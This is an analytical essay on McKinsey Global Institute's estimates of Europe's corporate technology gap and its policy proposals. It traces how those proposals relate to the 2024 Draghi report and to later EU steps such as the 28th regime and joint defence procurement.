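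The 23 percent matters most. By counting Europe's entire share as at stake, MGI in effect compared a Europe that gets its full share of the gains with one that gets nothing. This is a defensible worst case for selling technology, since the second-placed company in some digital markets earns very little, but it makes no sense for using technology. A European factory can buy American software, and 46 percent of the European organisations in McKinsey's survey had already adopted AI. If Europe lost only 30 percent of its share, in line with the report's average adoption score of 0.7, the third method would give about €1.1–2.1 trillion, close to the other two. Europe's share of world output will probably also fall below 23 percent by 2040 as Asian economies grow, which would lower the estimate further.

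MGI did not model how a loss to European companies would affect the European economy. If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Frankfurt, the wages it pays there count towards German GDP even though the profits go abroad. Workers laid off by a struggling European company can find other jobs, and small firms may grow as large ones shrink. MGI listed such effects and, as an illustration, put the loss at €1–2 trillion if only profits moved abroad.

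MGI's own inputs therefore support an estimate of €1–2 trillion a year better than one of €2–4 trillion. Even the lower estimate is of losses to companies, part of which would not be a loss to Europe.

MGI nevertheless compared the larger sum with economy-wide totals, equating it to 30–70 percent of the forecast increase in European GDP from 2019 to 2040. It estimated that losing this value would reduce annual growth by a full percentage point. The percentages imply total growth of about €6 trillion, on top of output of roughly €17.5 trillion in 2019. Losing €2–4 trillion of that growth would reduce the annual rate by about 0.4 to 0.9 points, so a full point is slightly too high even at the top of the range. In *Addressing Europe's corporate technology gap*, published by Project Syndicate, McKinsey told a wider public that the sum could pay every European €500 a month. However, governments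 could distribute only the part they collected in tax.

### Four of 14 technologies in 2025

McKinsey updated the count in January 2025 in *Europe in the intelligent age*, a report with the World Economic Forum. According to the report, Europe now competed effectively with the United States and China in four of 14 critical technologies. Large European companies had invested €700 billion a year less than American ones between 2015 and 2022, and their returns on capital were four percentage points lower, compared with three points in the earlier study.

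gasworld's *Europe only competitive in four of 14 technologies* lists the four as quantum computing, bioengineering, advanced connectivity, and a group of carbon-capture and recycling technologies. In 2022, Europe had lagged in quantum computing, biotechnology and connectivity. AI and cloud computing again ranked low, and so did renewable energy, although in 2022 Europe had been level in clean technology, which includes renewables. Europe's position may have changed in some of these fields, but the two counts cannot show whether it has gained or lost ground, because the categories differ and competing effectively is an easier test than leading.

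The value at stake stayed at €2–4 trillion a year by 2040, even though the list of technologies had grown from ten to 14. In 2022 the figure referred to value added that European companies could miss. The World Economic Forum's *Europe in the intelligent age* page describes it as GDP that Europe could lose, but MGI had not modelled the step from companies' value added to GDP.

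## What the reports recommended and how the EU debate used them

MGI used its trillion-euro estimates to argue for action. In 2019 it set five broad priorities for getting more out of AI, and in 2022 it proposed 11 more specific initiatives, many of which only the EU could carry out. Several of these initiatives reappear in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi's team cited MGI's 2022 report, but most of the shared ideas are older than both reports.

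### Five priorities in 2019

The five priorities were start-ups, established firms, the digital single market, skills and the management of disruption.

To help start-ups, MGI wanted Europe to link its regional hubs, because its engineers, universities and investors are spread across many cities, none of which can match Silicon Valley alone. MGI's later data support the claim that Europe's start-ups are more dispersed. In its 2022 report, it found that 28 percent of Europe's venture-backed start-ups were based in Berlin, London, Paris or Stockholm, while 47 percent of American ones were in the four largest US hubs. It is less certain that linking hubs can replace having people and companies close together. MGI itself observed that many founders first learn their trade at a large technology company and then start their own with money from its stock options. This path works best where such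 companies already exist.

MGI also wanted governments to act as early customers. A young company with an untested product struggles to find its first large buyer. A contract with a city hospital brings in revenue without the founders giving up shares, and it shows other hospitals that the product works. But officials may choose badly, or tender rules may require a track record that no new company has.

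Governments have the least influence over the priority for established firms, even though MGI's €2.7 trillion estimate depends on it most. They have more control over the digital single market and workers' skills.

Managing disruption has large economic benefits in MGI's model. If better retraining and job placement cut the model's deduction for transition costs and other losses by a tenth, the net gain would rise by almost €200 billion a year.

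### Eleven initiatives in 2022

In the 2022 report, MGI traced Europe's lag mainly to fragmented markets, weak technology clusters, scarce risk capital and slow regulation. It called the 11 initiatives it proposed a "thought starter" and acknowledged that many had been debated for years.

| Aim | Initiative | Evidence or example from MGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 28th regime for high-growth firms | Growing firms rank unharmonised rules as their second-biggest barrier |
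| Scale | Cross-border mergers and a complete single market | Industrial leaders consider the single market 75% complete |
| Scale | More basic research and scale-up capital | Later-stage funding is about a tenth of the US level |
| Scale | Pooled procurement and research support | 0.2% of public purchasing pooled, against 45% in the US |
| Scale | More support for poorer regions | Fiscal transfers within the US are four times those within the EU |
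| Speed | Weighing innovation against precaution | Privacy and self-driving rules may push activity abroad |
| Speed | Fast-track approval | Patenting is half as fast as in the US |
| Speed | Faster job changes and retraining | Danish rules protect workers rather than particular jobs |
| Level playing field | Room for small firms around digital monopolies | The Digital Markets Act allows fines of 10% of turnover |
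| Level playing field | Debate on protecting young technology firms | Low valuations make them easy takeover targets |
| Level playing field | More investment in talent | Europe draws 35% of migrant inventors, the US 60% |

The 11 proposals expanded some of the five 2019 priorities. The idea of governments as early customers grew into joint procurement across countries, and the digital single market became one part of a broader effort to reduce national barriers. The proposals on merger rules, protection for young firms and looser consumer protection had no counterpart among the 2019 priorities. Managing disruption narrowed to a proposal for moving workers between jobs more quickly. MGI's advice to companies, such as giving more employees shares and buying smaller firms regularly, was now separate from the 11 proposals.

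The change follows from the new diagnosis. A national government can encourage existing firms to use technology, for example by paying for training. But MGI thought Europe needed bigger markets and pooled budgets to also produce large technology companies.

MGI's comparisons sometimes exaggerate how little Europe spends. It compared Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, at about €14 billion a year, with an American federal research budget of $165 billion. But most European public research money comes from national governments, and by MGI's own count European public research spending totalled $124 billion in 2020, compared with $144 billion in the United States. The shortfall in total spending is modest, but Europe lacks a single body that can make a large, risky investment.

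### Joint procurement

According to MGI, European governments spend about €2 of every €1,000 of public purchasing through a common European channel, compared with $450 of every $1,000 spent by the federal government in the United States. MGI proposed that a "coalition of the willing" buy more together, starting with defence and extending to areas such as medical and educational technology.

This would include pre-commercial procurement, in which public bodies pay for development before a product exists. Suppose five health ministries want software that finds tumours in scans. They could pay four companies for prototypes, drop the weakest after tests, and place one order for hospitals in all five countries, giving the winner a larger initial market than any single ministry could offer.

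The US federal share of 45 percent is a poor target for Europe, though. It is so high partly because the federal government runs the armed forces, and MGI noted that the United States spends four times as much on defence and space as all European states together. Europe could not approach that share without moving defence budgets to the EU. A finance minister would also want to know how much several countries could save by buying the same tank or scanner, and MGI's figure is of little help in estimating that.

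National control is the main obstacle. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank that supported Draghi's call for defence consolidation, warned that member states had been reluctant to give Brussels more power over defence policy and procurement. Governments that pay for a joint order want some of the factories at home, and dividing the work to satisfy them all can use up the savings. A coalition of willing states avoids the veto but loses much of the scale if a large buyer stays out. Kirkegaard, Gros and colleagues (2025), in *Is Draghi Right*, a Martens Centre collection, saw some hope that member states would agree on common debt for defence, since they all benefit from it.

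### A 28th regime for growing companies

A start-up in Lisbon that opens offices in Berlin and Warsaw has to deal with Portuguese, German and Polish company law and three sets of rules on taxing employees' stock options. MGI considered full harmonisation of such rules "all but impossible in short time frames", so it proposed a common rule book on top of the national ones. A high-growth firm that opted in and complied could operate throughout Europe, while other firms would keep their national rules.

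As evidence, MGI reported that about 70 percent of European unicorns, start-ups valued at over $1 billion, had become at least partly global before reaching that value, compared with 50 percent of American ones. Mario Draghi (2024) added in *The future of European competitiveness* that 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Neither figure isolates the effect of company law, because founders also move to be near investors and customers. A new legal form would not remove language barriers between European markets or make pension funds more willing to buy shares.

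If the regime is limited to company law and insolvency, governments can agree more easily, but the firm in Lisbon still faces three tax and employment systems. If it includes labour law, trade unions can object that companies will opt in to escape national protections. Draghi proposed starting with company law, insolvency and "a few key aspects" of labour law and taxation, and widening the scope later.

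Earlier versions of the idea had limited success. Since 2004 large firms have been able to form a European Company, but it requires €120,000 of capital and leaves many matters to national law. The European Commission proposed a simpler form for small firms in 2008, but withdrew it in 2014 because member states could not agree. Mario Monti, a former EU commissioner, discussed the idea under the name "28th regime" in a 2010 report on the single market. MGI added the focus on fast-growing firms.

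### Faster approval

MGI wanted European regulators to work more quickly in technologies where Europe hopes to lead, as they had in the pandemic, and to accept occasional failures. It reported that the European Medicines Agency authorised COVID-19 vaccines in about six months instead of the usual one to two years.

Europe could approve medicines faster. According to Draghi, the median approval time for new medicines in 2022 was 430 days in Europe and 334 in the United States. But the vaccines were a special case, because regulators put other work aside and examined trial results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. An agency can do this for a few urgent products. If it gave every application priority, it would need many more staff to avoid delays.

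MGI also made the more controversial proposal to ease some consumer protection so that companies could test new products sooner. Its own evidence is mixed. On an OECD scale where a lower score means fewer barriers to competition, Europe scored 1.4, the United States 1.7 and China 3.0. MGI cited research showing that European and American regulators are about equally cautious overall. Europe approved its first biosimilar, a near-copy of a biological medicine, almost a decade before the United States did, but it was slower with self-driving cars and genetically modified crops. The evidence supports reviewing particular rules much more than it supports a general retreat from precaution.

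### How far the reports travelled

The 2022 report first entered the wider debate through articles its authors wrote for Project Syndicate and Friends of Europe. These articles are evidence of MGI's efforts to be heard, not of policymakers taking up its proposals.

After presenting the report's results at a workshop, a participant also shared it on Futurium, a European Commission website for online discussion, in a post titled *Securing Europe's Competitiveness. Addressing its Technology Gap*. The post shows that the report reached a policy discussion, but not whether the Commission agreed with it.

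A much more important opening came in September 2023, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on competitiveness. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, was already preparing a report on the single market, which EU leaders received in April 2024. Eunews (2024) reported that Draghi saw continuity between the two projects. Letta proposed a European code of business law that firms could opt into, which is another name for a 28th regime.

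Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness*, came out on 9 September 2024 in two parts, a strategy (Part A) and a longer volume of analysis (Part B). Part B's chapter on digital technology cites MGI's 2022 report in an endnote. The chapter's notes also list McKinsey's 2023 study of generative AI and two editions of its *Quantum Technology Monitor*, but not MGI's 2019 paper. They include four works by Boston Consulting Group, a rival firm, so the chapter did not favour McKinsey over other consultancies. In Part A, the notes to the opening chapter and the chapter on innovation list no McKinsey work.

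The similarities between the proposals go beyond these notes. MGI had already proposed versions of three measures that Draghi recommended. One was an "Innovative European Company", a legal status that would let a start-up open subsidiaries across the EU without incorporating separately in each country. The others were an agency for high-risk research modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and more pension money in innovative firms. Draghi went further than MGI on protecting young industries. MGI had asked for a debate on the idea and urged great care, whereas he was prepared to use "a full range of trade-distorting measures" until promising industries reached sufficient scale.

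Ideas that appear in both MGI's reports and the EU debate may come from a common source. When MGI discussed a "European DARPA", it pointed to JEDI, an existing non-profit initiative with an initial budget of €50–100 million. France and Germany called for changes to EU merger rules in February 2019, after the Commission blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom. Draghi included no separate chapter on the single market because he thought Letta had already covered it.

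MGI and Draghi both wrote that Europe's fragmentation hinders the creation of "large, integrated data sets for training AI models". The shared wording is weak evidence that Draghi's team borrowed from MGI, because MGI credited the point to a 2021 report by the Commission and the European Investment Bank. Draghi's team, working with the Commission, could easily have used that report directly.

An endnote shows that Draghi's staff used MGI's 2022 report somewhere in their analysis, but not that a recommendation would have been different without it. Evidence that MGI influenced Draghi would be something like a draft that changed after his staff read the report, or an account from someone who took part.

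The official list of contributors is also an unreliable guide to who shaped Draghi's report. The European Environmental Bureau was listed but told reporters that it had taken no part, despite asking to meet Draghi's team, according to Euronews' *Draghi's landmark EU report slammed as one-sided* (2024). Business still plainly had far better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024), written with the German group LobbyControl, counted 157 corporate contributions out of 236, and only 12 from NGOs, trade unions, and consumer and patient groups.

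### Objections to the diagnosis and the remedies

MGI and Draghi both attributed most of Europe's lag to its weak technology sector. The finding is more credible because MGI used the accounts of large companies, while Draghi used output per hour in whole industries. Draghi found that, excluding the main digital industries, productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year in the United States and 0.6 percent in ten EU countries from 2000 to 2019. He put the gap for the full EU close to zero.

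Critics could reply that almost any economy looks ordinary without its best industry. Draghi's figures also point to a second weakness, because American productivity grew quickly in finance and professional services. He linked this growth to their heavy use of digital technology. MGI's company comparison could hardly have shown this, since it excluded most financial firms. Europe may therefore gain a good deal from getting banks and law firms to use software better, regardless of who sells it. That was closer to MGI's priority in 2019 than to its programme in 2022.

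Looser merger rules are harder to defend. MGI wanted European companies to merge across borders and governments to stop shielding "national champions", so that more companies would compete at the European level, as carmakers already do. Draghi made a similar case for telecoms, where the EU has 34 groups of mobile operators and the United States has a handful. He argued that larger operators could invest more, and proposed that competition authorities assess telecoms mergers against the whole EU market.

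Customers buy mobile service in one country, so a merger that looks harmless at EU level can still reduce their choices. If two of a country's three operators merged, its residents would have only two to choose from, even if the new company held only 2 percent of the EU market. A merger between a Portuguese and a Polish operator would leave customers in each country with as many choices as before, but it would save less because masts in Portugal cannot serve Poland. The mergers that save the most are therefore often the ones most likely to raise prices.

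To address some of these concerns, Draghi called for firm action against companies that abuse their position and more weight for binding investment promises. He also warned that defending national champions can stifle competition and innovation. These safeguards would help, though regulators find it easier to block a merger than to undo its effects. *The Draghi Report* (2024), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepted his account of Europe's decline but judged his competition proposals only "half-right".

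Merging banks or phone companies would also do little to close the gap in returns, which by MGI's own figures lay mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals. MGI's answer was that bigger firms support networks of innovative suppliers. That is plausible, but it is a slow and indirect way to build a European software industry.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the politics of Draghi's report, saying that large parts of it read like a "corporate wishlist" for deregulation. The imbalance among contributors is a good reason to check the regulatory proposals closely, particularly where companies would save money and the public would bear the risk. It is a weaker reason to doubt the productivity figures, which come largely from public statistics.

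### After the Draghi report

The European Commission quickly put Draghi's proposals on its agenda. In January 2025 it presented the Competitiveness Compass, which builds on his analysis, according to the Commission's page *The future of European competitiveness*. In the Compass, the Commission promised to propose a 28th regime. A year later, in Davos, von der Leyen named the planned company form "EU Inc." and said founders should be able to register such a company online within 48 hours.

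The votes needed to pass any such law depend on its legal basis. Governments adopted the European Company under a treaty article that requires unanimity, and the same requirement helped to block the 2008 proposal. The article for single-market laws requires only a qualified majority but does not cover taxation or employees' rights. Draghi suggested that, if governments deadlocked, willing member states go ahead on their own, which the treaties allow for groups of at least nine. A start-up would then have one set of rules in those countries and national rules everywhere else.

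Joint procurement has advanced furthest in defence, under pressure from Russia's war in Ukraine. In May 2025 EU governments created SAFE, a fund of up to €150 billion in loans, mainly for weapons that countries buy together. National governments borrow the money and remain the buyers, so SAFE can increase joint purchasing considerably while barely changing the share of spending that the EU controls.
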